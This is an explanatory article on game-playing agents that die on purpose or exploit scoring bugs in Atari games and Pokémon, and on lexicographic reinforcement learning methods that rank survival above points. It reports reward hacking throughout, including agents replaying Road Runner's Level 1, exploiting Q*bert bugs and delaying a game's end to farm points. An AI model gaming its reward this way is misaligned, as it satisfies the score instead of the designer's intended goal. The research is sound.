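An appendix to that paper sorts the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. In the easy ones, an agent can reach a high score by exploring only through occasional random moves. Bellemare and colleagues say that this method finds a score exploit if it "maximizes the score without achieving the game's stated objective". They list eight games where it does: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up n Down.

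They call the classification rough and do not describe the individual exploits, so a game's place on the list does not show that agents die on purpose in it. Q*bert, where another agent learned to jump to its death, is not one of the eight games. It is listed with those that are hard to explore but give points often.

### Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased along a desert road by a coyote. According to *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari environments for research, the player starts with three lives and loses one if the coyote catches the bird or the bird hits a hazard such as a truck or a land mine. The player earns points for eating seeds along the road and for destroying the coyote.

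*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains the exploit. If the bird dies at a precise moment in Level 1, the game makes the player repeat part of the level. The agent collects points there a second time, and these points are worth more to it than those it could earn on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also mentions a score exploit in Road Runner. According to the paper, agents typically use it to reach superhuman scores and play very differently from people. The best human game recorded for the paper scored 20,200, while the agents that Bellemare and colleagues trained averaged about 25,000 to 51,000.

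A high score alone does not show that an agent dies on purpose. One high-scoring agent used A3C, a learning algorithm that trains on several copies of a game at once. It averaged 36,934 in the stochastic version of Road Runner and 41,059 in the deterministic version. According to the paper, training in the deterministic version used life-loss termination, which ends an episode when the agent loses a life, so an agent trained that way has no reason to die to repeat Level 1.

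### Why a weak player stays on Level 1

Saunders and colleagues do not say how many points each level is worth, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent is near the end of Level 1. If it dies there, it repeats a stretch worth 1,000 points and returns to the same place with one fewer life. If it goes on to Level 2, it earns an average of 400 points per life. There is no discounting and no penalty for dying.

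On its last life, the agent should go on to Level 2, because dying would end the game. With two lives, going on is worth 800 points. Dying is worth 1,400 points, 1,000 for the repeated stretch plus 400 for the last life on Level 2, so by the break-even condition the agent should die. With three lives, it should die twice and then go on.

The result changes if the agent gets better at Level 2.

| Average points per life on Level 2 | Go on with all three lives | Die twice, then go on |
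|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 900 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 4,500 |

A player who can earn more than 1,000 points per life on Level 2 should go straight there. But an agent that learns by trial and error improves gradually, and improving from 400 to 500 points per life on Level 2 is not enough to justify giving up the exploit. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's play do not raise its score, although a very different way of playing would. They add that a human player would never get stuck there.

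The exploit also gives the agent less practice on Level 2, which it plays in the example with one life per game instead of three. If it died at the end of Level 1 every time, regardless of how many lives it had left, it would never reach Level 2 but would still earn 2,000 points per game, compared with 1,200 for continuing to Level 2 with all three lives.

Agents can get stuck in a similar way without dying. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. The game's goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, but the agents could score well without attempting it.

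### A penalty larger than the best score

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether human supervision could let an agent learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose one outcome in each game to treat as one. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on Level 1. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers.

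For comparison, they also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe. At first a person blocked these agents' catastrophic actions, but later the agents could take them and receive the penalty. The penalty exceeded the best score that any agent had reached without supervision by 15,000 in Road Runner and by 46 in Pong, so no reward after a catastrophe should have been large enough to make it worthwhile.

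The penalty in Road Runner applied only to deaths on Level 1. This matters in the invented example because the agent eventually loses all three lives whether or not it uses the exploit. Without discounting, a penalty for every lost life would reduce its total reward equally either way, so its choice would not change. A penalty for deaths on Level 1 affects only the exploit, and any penalty above 600 makes going on the better option.

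The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no supervision, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. In Road Runner, the agent sometimes got stuck in a way of playing that killed it quickly and brought large negative rewards, so the score exploit cannot explain those deaths.

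The team investigated the cause only in Pong. They measured how often an agent still attempted the forbidden move when a program was blocking that move. They compared agents that were still learning with agents whose learning they had switched off. They also compared choosing actions at random, according to the network's probabilities, with always taking the most likely action.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game, still learning | Attempts per game, learning switched off |
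|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not reduce the attempts, but switching off learning did. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new experience. Once the agent rarely went near the bottom of the screen, it had few recent examples of the penalty to learn from, so it had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn how bad it was. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

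This is good evidence for Pong, where the penalty was the agent's only reason to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Forgetting could also have caused deaths in Road Runner, but so could poor play, and the team did not run the same test there. The break-even condition gives the best choice for an agent that knows the true values, but an agent that has to estimate them can still die when the penalty is larger than the condition requires.

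In the paper's main method, a person watched the game for 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and the team then trained a second neural network, the blocker, to make the same decisions. This method did not rely on the agent remembering a penalty. In Road Runner, agents without oversight died once every 200 frames on average. With the better of two blockers, they died once every 10,000 frames. The agent had found ways to die that the earlier blocker missed. These rates include accidental deaths, so they don't measure how many deaths were part of the exploit.

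### Jumping off with the enemy in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents for this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that improves a neural network through random changes and selection:

1. Start with a network whose settings are random.
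2. Make 798 copies, each with different random changes.
3. Let each copy play one game and rank the copies by score.
4. Average the best 50, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and return to step 2 with the result.

Each game continued through all the agent's lives, up to a limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end games at the first death because they wanted agents to be able to learn strategies that spanned several lives. The method uses the total score without discounting, so earning the same points sooner, as in the maze, is no advantage in itself unless the game is about to reach the step limit.

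One Q*bert agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the first level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent points. The agent then repeated this. The team ran each version of the training three times per game, but the paper does not report how many of those runs produced this behaviour.

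In the first version of the paper, from February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that the agent lost a life but earned enough points from the enemy to gain an extra one. Suppose the game gives an extra life every 1,000 points and the enemy is worth 1,000. Each jump then earns back the life it loses, and the agent can continue indefinitely. If the enemy is worth 500, the agent gets back only half a life per jump on average, so it can jump about twice as many times as its original lives would allow.

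In the conference version of *Back to Basics*, published in July 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues say instead that the behaviour "turned out to be a known bug". For a reason they could not identify, the game does not count the jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it without needing extra lives. The Inverse article *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* quotes the original explanation.

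The correction changes what a designer could do about the behaviour. If the agent lost a life with each jump, a large enough penalty for losing a life would stop it from jumping. But if the number of lives never falls, the penalty never applies, and neither does life-loss termination, which ends the episode when that number drops. Jumping is then the better choice whenever it earns more points than normal play would in the same time.

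The same paper describes another Q*bert exploit, which does not involve dying. The agent completes the first level and then jumps between platforms, seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score rises to nearly a million within the step limit. This bug was previously unknown, and players have since reproduced it on an original Atari console.

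The scoring bug accounts for the paper's highest Q*bert result, an average of 263,242 in one of the three runs. The trained agent triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games and scored poorly in the other 22. Eight scores of about a million, averaged over 30 games, come to roughly 267,000, which is close to the reported result. The average therefore doesn't show how many points an agent can earn by jumping off the pyramid.

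### Position, a repeated level or points

Dying can put an agent in a better position, as in the maze and possibly in Bub's deaths in Bubble Bobble. In Road Runner, dying lets the agent collect points again from a level it can already play. In Q*bert, the agent earns points because its death also kills an enemy.

| Case | What the agent gains | Can it pay without discounting? | Does life-loss termination remove the incentive? |
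|---|---|---|---|
| The maze | A position closer to the reward | No | Yes |
| Road Runner | A repeat of part of Level 1 | Yes, for a weak player | Yes |
| Q*bert | Points for the enemy | Yes | No, because the game records no lost life |

Greater skill affects each case differently. A player who finds a faster route through the maze has less reason to die, and a Road Runner player who masters Level 2 has none. In Q*bert, better play on later levels would stop the agent from dying on purpose only if it earned points faster than the jumps, or if the agent could no longer find an enemy to kill by jumping.

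Road Runner's repeated level also resembles the boat-racing game from the first section, because both agents found points they could collect more than once. Dharna and colleagues report that the boat hit three targets each time they reappeared and scored about 20% more than human players on average. The boat only had to wait for its targets to return, but the Road Runner agent had to die to play its stretch of road again.

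### Later Atari agents

At least one later agent died on purpose to reach a better position. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising places it has already found and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, it learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance sooner, because losing a life carried no penalty. For the version that learned to return to those places by playing, the team ended each Montezuma's Revenge episode at the first death. They describe this as a way to deal with a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment.

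It is less clear whether later agents still die for points in Road Runner. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists an average human score of 7,845, compared with 243,026 for Agent57, 399,512 for MEME and 999,999 for its own agent. The agents' scores could come from mastering the later levels or, if they had enough lives, from repeating easy ones many times. In Q*bert, Go-Explore reached 999,975 points while exploring, but the score does not show whether the agent used either of the 2018 exploits.

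Agents have continued to exploit scoring in ways that do not involve dying. *Agent57* (2020) compares two versions of an earlier agent called R2D2 on one game. The first finished the game with about 30,000 points. The second could adjust its own discount factor, and by choosing very high values it learned to delay the end of the game and collect about 140,000. Very high discount factors make dying less attractive in the maze, but here they gave the agent a reason not to finish.

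*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another score exploit in Montezuma's Revenge. A search program jumped off a rope while carrying a key and hit a platform with a rolling skull, and a bug used up the key and awarded points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the program could fetch it and repeat this indefinitely without leaving the level. The researchers added a check that recognises the jump and marks that branch of the search as dead, although the character is still alive.

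## Putting survival first: lexicographic reinforcement learning

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, some agents kept dying in Road Runner even though the penalty for dying was larger than the best score any unsupervised agent had reached. A designer can also keep survival out of the score by using lexicographic reinforcement learning. The agent receives a separate reward for each goal, and the designer ranks the goals instead of adding the rewards together. An agent that ranks lives first should never trade a life for points. Researchers have worked on algorithms for this since the 1990s, and the harder part has been giving the lower-ranked goals any influence.

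### Narrowing down the policies

A lexicographically optimal policy is one that remains after a process of elimination:

1. Work out the return that each possible policy can expect on the first goal, and keep only the policies with the highest.
2. Among these, keep only the policies with the highest expected return on the second goal.
3. Continue down the ranking to the last goal.

In the maze from the first section, dying is worth 86.0 and walking is worth 66.9. An agent that ranks reward first still dies there, because it eliminates walking in step 1, before it compares lives.

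If lives come first, step 1 keeps every policy that never loses a life, including walking to the corner, taking a long detour and standing still. Step 2 then picks walking to the corner, which is probably what the designer wanted.

The same agent also refuses risks that most players would take. Suppose a door beside the route leads to 1,000 points but carries a 0.1% chance of death. Going through the door leaves the agent with an average of 2.999 lives instead of 3, so step 1 eliminates that option.

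Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a strict order "too rigid" for this reason. They add slack, a small loss on a higher-ranked goal that the designer will tolerate for the sake of the goals below it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, write the elimination step with slack as

Πᵢ₊₁ = all policies π in Πᵢ for which (the highest Jᵢ in Πᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ.

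Here Πᵢ is the set of policies still under consideration, Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on goal i, and εᵢ is the slack for that goal. With a slack of 0.01 expected lives, the agent accepts the door, which reduces its expected lives by only 0.001. The death warp uses up a whole life, so an agent that must choose a single route still walks.

Wray and colleagues also let the ranking depend on the situation. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, using those roads comes first, with no slack. If the driver is rested, travel time comes first, with some slack so that the route can include more of those roads. A game designer could use the same idea to allow slack on early lives and none on the last.

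### Learning one goal at a time

No program can list every policy for a game of any size, so the agent has to reach the same result by learning. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari showed in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, a 1998 paper, how to extend Q-learning, the method behind DQN, to ranked goals. The program keeps a separate Q-value for each goal and repeats these steps:

1. In the current state, start with every available action. Keep those with the highest Q-value for the first goal, then those among them with the highest for the second, and so on.
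2. Take one of the remaining actions, apart from occasional random moves to explore.
3. Record the reward for each goal and the next state.
4. For each goal, move the Q-value of that action towards the reward plus the discount factor times the highest Q-value in the next state. In looking for the highest, consider only actions that the higher-ranked goals leave available there.

In the maze, the restriction in step 4 gives the agent a reason to walk. Suppose the agent ranks lives first, and dying takes 10 steps from anywhere along its route. Without the restriction, the program would calculate the reward for each action as if the agent could still choose to die on the next step and collect 86.0. Walking one step and standing still for one step would both be worth 0.99 × 86.0, or 85.1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer walking. With the restriction, the agent can't choose to die,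 so walking is worth 66.9 and waiting a step before walking is worth 66.2.

Gabor and colleagues prove that problems with a finite number of states and actions have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided the program can calculate each goal's reward separately. They then argue that learning goal by goal converges, because the first goal's values settle regardless of the others. After that, the set of actions available for the second goal stops changing, so its values can settle too.

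They tested a related learning algorithm on tic-tac-toe. The program's first goal was to win, or at least draw, and its second was to finish quickly. For comparison, they trained another program with only the first goal. Against an opponent whose play was one quarter random, the program with two goals avoided defeat in all the endings it could reach, compared with 74% for the other program. Its wins took an average of 3.28 steps, compared with 4.2 for the other program.

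Most of that gap came from exploration. The program with two goals started with a value of zero for the second goal, so moves it had never tried looked quicker than familiar ones, and it tried more of them. When Gabor and colleagues made the program with one goal explore more, it avoided defeat about as well as the program with two.

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that their algorithms for ranked goals converge to lexicographically optimal policies. The algorithms based on Q-values filter actions in much the same way, but keep any action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best. The tolerance is needed because learned Q-values are estimates. If two actions both preserve three lives, the program might estimate 3.01 for one and 2.98 for the other. An exact comparison would choose the first, however many points the second offered.

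The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the errors in the estimates and smaller than any real difference the designer cares about. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), Skalse and colleagues' method requires very small tolerances. Tolerances this small can absorb errors, but they can't express a designer's willingness to accept a noticeable loss.

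### Where the Bellman equation fails

Designers can also relax a ranking with a threshold, a fixed level beyond which further improvement on a goal doesn't count. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, allowing arrival up to 20% later than the fastest possible time is slack, while requiring arrival within 30 minutes is a threshold.

Gabor and colleagues introduce thresholds with the story of an ass standing between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it stays where it is and eventually starves. They solve this by counting food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive, and then minimizing the number of stolen plates. Every policy that provides enough food is equally good on the first goal, so the ass can choose among them using the second. They point out that a lower-ranked goal is useful only if several policies tie for best on the goal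 above it.

A similar threshold for a game would be "keep at least one life". Under this threshold, three lives are no better than one, so the agent may die at any time except on its last life. In the maze, it would use the death warp while it had lives to spare and walk when it was down to one. It would play just like an agent with no penalty for dying, except that on its last life it would refuse any avoidable risk of game over, however small.

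Thresholds and slack both cause problems for Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman equation, the general form of the rule that sets DQN's targets. The equation assumes that the best action depends only on the current state, and that the agent will take the highest-valued action in each state it reaches.

Thresholds can break the assumption that the current state contains enough information to choose the best action. Suppose an agent's first goal is to score at least 50 points and its second is to keep its lives. At a fork, the left path gives 50 points but risks death, and the right path is safe but gives no points. An agent that already has 50 points should go right, and one with none should go left. If the state doesn't include the score, the two agents are in the same state, and no single Q-value can be correct for both. Gabor and colleagues' equation for goals with thresholds gives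 only a lower bound on the true value, and they warn that it may miss the best policies.

The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this when the first goal is to keep the worst cost along a route as low as possible. A corridor with a danger of 5 doesn't change the worst cost for an agent that has already passed a danger of 8, but it raises the worst cost for one whose highest so far is 3. The algorithm therefore records the worst cost so far as part of the state, which gives it many more states to evaluate.

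The program calculates a value as if the agent will always do what is best for the first goal, but slack lets the agent do something slightly worse at every step, and the losses add up. Wray and colleagues prove that if the agent gives up at most η per step, the discounted total loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η/(1 − γ). To keep this total within δ, they set η to (1 − γ)δ.

This protects the first goal but can make the slack useless. Suppose the agent in the maze ranks reward first and lives second, and its designer would give up 19.1 of return, the difference between the two routes, to save a life. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slack per step is 0.191. Walking one step before dying returns 85.1, about 0.86 less than dying immediately. That loss exceeds the slack, so the agent dies immediately.

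Raising the slack to 0.87 per step would let the agent walk, but it would also let the agent stand still, since waiting one step and then dying is worth 85.1 too. Walking and standing still both keep the agent's lives, so it has no reason to prefer walking and may never move. The bound on its total loss would also rise to 87, which is more than the agent could have earned.

Tercan and Prabhu found the same failure in a small grid maze. The agent's first goal is to reach an exit, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct path takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while the path around it takes four. Suppose the exit is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. Going around lowers the discounted reward by 1.97, so the slack must be at least 1.97 to allow the detour. But when the agent is next to the exit, walking into a wall instead of leaving lowers the discounted reward by only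 1.00. A slack that allows the detour therefore also allows the agent to walk into the wall at every step. They show that one slack can work for the whole maze only if the discount factor is below about 0.62.

A threshold does no better there. With discounting, only the final step into the exit reaches a threshold of 100, because every earlier step has a lower value. Everywhere else, the agent considers only the exit and walks straight over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action has a value of 100 because the agent could still reach the exit later, so it never has to leave.

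In a longer maze, four rows of tiles cross the agent's path. The first and last carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. Slack cannot make the agent go around only the rows with the higher penalty, though that would be the natural choice. With the same exit and discount factor, a detour around the last row lowers the discounted value of the exit by 1.97, and a detour around the row before it lowers that value by 1.93. Any slack that permits the detour around the last row therefore permits the other one too, because slack limits how much value each detour can lose, regardless of the penalty it avoids.

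Tercan and Prabhu say that Wray and colleagues' bound is often too tight for the preferences designers have. They also cite researchers who found that planning with more slack than the bound allows can still be useful in practice, although the guarantee no longer holds.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-based methods train a neural network to choose actions directly, instead of comparing Q-values. They gradually change the network's settings, using an estimate of the gradient, the direction of change that raises the return fastest. When goals are ranked, each goal has its own gradient, and the method has to improve performance on the lower goals without undoing progress on the higher ones.

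Skalse and colleagues' policy-based algorithms use Lagrange multipliers for this. While the program improves a lower goal, it adds a penalty for doing worse on a higher one, and it adjusts the size of the penalty as training goes on. Qiu and colleagues instead remove the harmful part of each change:

1. Play for a while and estimate the gradient for each goal.
2. Pick one goal at random to improve, with each equally likely.
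3. Find the direction closest to that goal's gradient that, to a first approximation, does not lower any goal ranked above it.
4. If no such direction exists, move up one rank and try again.
5. Change the settings slightly in the chosen direction and return to step 1.

Suppose a policy has just two settings, caution and speed, and the agent ranks survival above points. The gradient for survival is (1, 0), so more caution helps and speed makes no difference. The gradient for points is (−3, 4), so less caution and more speed would earn more points. Step 3 removes the part that would reduce caution, leaving (0, 4), so the agent speeds up and stays as cautious as before.

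If the gradient for points were (−3, 0), nothing would remain after the removal. The agent could score more only by being less careful, so it would learn nothing further about points. Qiu and colleagues choose the goal at random partly to stop training from stalling in this way. They prove that the method converges if the gradients change smoothly and the steps are small enough, but it may settle on a local optimum, as the Road Runner agents did.

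Tercan and Prabhu's policy-based method uses a stricter version of step 3, requiring every change to improve the higher goals by a margin that the designer sets. Without the margin, a change that appears to leave survival unaffected can reduce it, because each change moves the policy some distance. Similarly, a person who starts out level across the side of a round hill and walks in a straight line soon goes downhill.

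The method was tested on two mazes in which thresholded Q-learning fails. In one, the first goal was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly. In 7 of 10 training runs, the agent learned a policy that succeeded in 90% of games. In the other maze, reaching the exit came first and avoiding bad tiles second, and only 4 of 10 runs succeeded after 4,000 games. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree by choosing left or right five times. The method succeeded with a suitable margin but failed with no margin, and thresholded Q-learning also failed.

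Qiu and colleagues compared the policy-based methods on a map with an obstacle between the start and a goal. The agent's first priority was to stay on the map, which earned a reward of 1 per step over 100 steps. Avoiding the obstacle came second and reaching the goal third. The table gives average returns over ten runs, after a million training steps.

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
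|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Qiu and colleagues, without the random choice of goal | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu and colleagues, full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to go around the obstacle. The others learned early to head straight for the goal and kept doing so. Qiu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and say both are sensitive to settings the user has to tune, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

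In a version with two goals, the full method reached both in either order of priority. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the order, the agent went around the other side of the obstacle. In the same two-goal version, Tercan and Prabhu's method avoided the obstacle but did not reliably reach the lower-ranked goal.

Under a strict lexicographic comparison, however, the full method ranks last in the table. It scored 98 on the first priority and the others scored 100, so performance on the obstacle should not affect the ranking. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration and count the task as completed. That judgement is sensible, but it relies on slack, a tolerance for small shortfalls on the first priority.

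In their other experiment, Qiu and colleagues ranked staying alive first. A simulated humanoid receives 5 points for each step before it falls, and separate rewards for moving forward and for using little force. They compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which used the default weighted sum of the three rewards. Each method trained for seven million steps in five runs.

| | Weighted sum | Ranked goals |
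|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying alive | 571 | 543 |
| Reward for moving forward | 62 | 108 |
| Cost of force used | 27 | 16 |

The humanoid with the weighted sum stayed up for about 114 steps, and the one that ranked survival first for about 109. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to their method picking goals at random, which means only part of the training is spent on survival. Ranking survival first makes it the goal that decides between policies, but the agent still has to learn how to survive.

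### Strict priority or a large penalty

The best argument for ranking objectives is that the designer doesn't need to know how many points a game offers. In the maze, the penalty needed to prevent the death warp grows with the reward in the corner, but an agent that ranks lives first needs no such adjustment. Tercan and Prabhu similarly argue that weighting goals with no common unit, such as money, time and carbon emissions, requires a lot of knowledge about the task.

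Thresholds can also select compromises that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose an agent can finish a level in one of three ways:

| Policy | Lives left | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 40 |
| Bold | 1 | 100 |

If each life is worth w points, the moderate policy beats the bold one only when w is above 60, and beats the careful one only when w is below 40. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a rule of "at least two lives, then points" selects the moderate policy. This supports using thresholds rather than strict priority, which would select the careful policy if lives came first and the bold one if points did.

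Saunders and colleagues found that agents playing Pong forgot how bad a catastrophe was once they rarely experienced one. Ranking lives above points does not solve this problem, because an agent with a separate estimate for lives can forget too. The ranking stops points from outweighing a life only if that estimate is right.

Strict priority can also lead to inaction. If every useful move carries some risk, an agent that ranks lives first does best by standing still. Murphy's program paused Tetris only when it was about to lose, but an agent that ranked survival first would have good reason to pause at the start of the game. Designers can prevent this with a time limit that takes a life when it runs out, but then the agent has a reason to move only because waiting is also dangerous.

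The other difficulty is that ties are rare. An agent that ranks lives first compares points only when moves carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens in a game with random events. The same difficulty would arise with Stockfish's ordinary evaluation. Gabor and colleagues require several policies to tie on the main goal. This condition holds in a simple maze, where many routes are perfectly safe, but rarely in a game like Road Runner.

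Most practical methods include some slack because it creates near-ties. But the designer must then decide how much risk to accept, which is the kind of judgement the ranking was supposed to avoid. The table shows how four agents with three lives would respond to three offers, each taken separately.

| Offer | Lives first, no slack | Lives first, slack of 0.01 | Keep at least one life | Penalty of 1,000 per life |
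|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1 points for certain death | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| 1,000 points at a 0.1% risk of death | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 point at a 0.5% risk of death | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

The penalty gives the most reasonable results here because it makes the acceptable risk depend on the gain. Slack limits only the risk, so the agent takes an allowed risk for 1 point as readily as for 1,000. If the slack applies separately to each decision, the agent can also use it repeatedly. Over a hundred decisions with a 1% risk of death each, it would lose about one life on average.

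A program can also lose the ranking of its goals when it combines them back into a single number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a method for training a language model to develop scientific ideas. It checks each idea against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If the idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, the reward is the number met out of all nine. An idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7. Multiplying the number of primary criteria met by 5 and always adding the number of secondary ones met would keep the primary criteria first, by the same rule that keeps checkmate above material in chess.

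In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also end up weighing safety against reward, although they call safety a "non-negotiable priority". The agent learns only from recorded data. The program first adjusts the policy to reduce the expected cost of safety violations, then adjusts it to raise the reward minus λ times that cost. If the total cost is above a limit set by the designer, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls, though never below zero.

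Suppose each lost life counts as 1 and the budget is 0.1 lives per game. If the agent loses an average of 0.3 lives, λ rises until it dies less often. If it loses none, λ falls and dying becomes more attractive again. In the maze, the best policy within this budget is to use the death warp in one game out of ten and walk in the other nine, for an average return of 68.8. The two routes are equally good when λ is 19.1, the same penalty per life at which the agent with a fixed penalty switched from dying to walking.

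## 2025 and 2026: language models that black out to travel in Pokémon

The agents in the earlier sections all tried to maximize a number or a ranked list of numbers. In 2025, two language models began playing Pokémon for live audiences, following a written instruction instead, and both sometimes died on purpose. They chose to do so based on what they had written down about the game, much of which was wrong.

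Death in Pokémon has mild consequences. The player travels with a party of up to six creatures that do the fighting, and a creature with no health left faints. When the whole party has fainted, the player "blacks out". In Pokémon Red and Blue, the versions these models played, the game then moves the player to the last Pokémon Center they used, a place that heals the party for free. The player loses half their money but keeps all badges, items and experience.

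The game doesn't count lives, so blacking out never leads to game over. In the break-even condition, the only penalty is losing half the player's money, so the penalty shrinks with each blackout. A player with 4,000 loses 2,000 the first time, 1,000 the second and 500 the third, and a player who is nearly broke loses almost nothing.

### What the models saw and wrote down

David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, started Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024. By early 2025, Anthropic was streaming it live, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, an April 2025 article based on an interview with Hershey, describes how Claude looked at the screen, wrote a paragraph of reasoning, pressed a button or two and looked again. Claude was bad at reading pixel art, so Hershey added an overlay and let Claude read some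 information from the game's memory. He deliberately gave it no route to follow.

A long game doesn't fit into the text a model can work with at one time, so Claude also kept notes, which it could rewrite or delete. *claude plays pokemon*, a blog post about the project, gives an example. Claude wrote that it was at the entrance of a Pokémon Center and would go in to heal next, but it was standing in front of an ordinary house. It realized this a few steps later, when nothing happened. According to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a second copy of Claude reviewed the play for a time and tried to stop the first from getting stuck.

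Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, set up Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives the details. Zhang's instructions told Gemini that its goal was to beat the game and that it should explore. The rest of the system worked as follows:

- Gemini received a screenshot and a text description of its surroundings drawn from the game's memory. When Zhang removed the picture for a while, it played about as well.
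- It kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with plans for exploring, preparing and choosing its team.
- Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of its actions. Every 1,000 turns, Gemini compressed the summaries again.
- Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same material and pointed out mistakes.
- Two further copies acted as tools, one for finding paths and one for solving puzzles with boulders.

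Zhang kept changing the system during the first run, which took 813 hours. The second run used a fixed version and finished the game in 406.5 hours.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) classes both systems as "zero-shot", meaning that their developers did not train the models on the game. Pokémon also has no running score. So these models had not learned to black out by discovering a reward for dying through trial and error.

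### Claude in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave on the way to Cerulean City, the site of the second gym. A Pokémon Center is just outside the entrance. A player who heals there and then blacks out in the cave returns to the entrance and has to start the crossing again.

Viewers who followed Claude's second run traced its blackouts to a mistake about the map. The road is called Route 4 on both sides of the mountain, and Claude wrongly concluded that it could reach Cerulean City by staying on the road. When Claude strayed into the cave and began to make progress, it got its party knocked out so that it could return to the entrance and keep looking for a path along the road. By viewers' counts, Claude took between 69 and 78 hours to get past Mt. Moon. One viewer said the loop ended when the second copy of Claude noticed that the first was repeating itself.

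In the third run, Claude again made all of its Pokémon faint in Mt. Moon, this time to escape from the cave. Engadget counts this among Claude's "more novel solutions", but when Claude woke up at a nearby Pokémon Center, it mistakenly concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon.

*on getting unstuck*, an essay on LessWrong, gives another explanation for what viewers had started calling the "blackout strategy". It attributes the repeated blackouts to Claude's belief that blacking out might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center, and uses this as an example of how a wrong assumption produces bad ideas.

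Press accounts disagree about whether Claude or Gemini expected a blackout to carry it across Mt. Moon. The evidence favours Claude. Engadget, which spoke to the developer, reports that Claude believed afterwards that it had crossed, and *on getting unstuck* also names Claude. Google's account of Gemini's blackouts does not mention Mt. Moon. The confusion is understandable because both models used the trick in nearly the same game within a few months of each other.

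What Claude expected before it blacked out is less certain. Engadget quotes Claude's decision to run from a wild Zubat, but not what it wrote before making its party faint. Claude may have expected to wake up in Cerulean City, or it may only have wanted to get out and then misread where it was. Its written reasoning from just before the blackout would help settle this, although what a model writes isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

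### What the blackouts cost

The money was probably the smallest loss. Claude also lost its progress through the cave and, in the third run, the notes that could have made the next attempt shorter.

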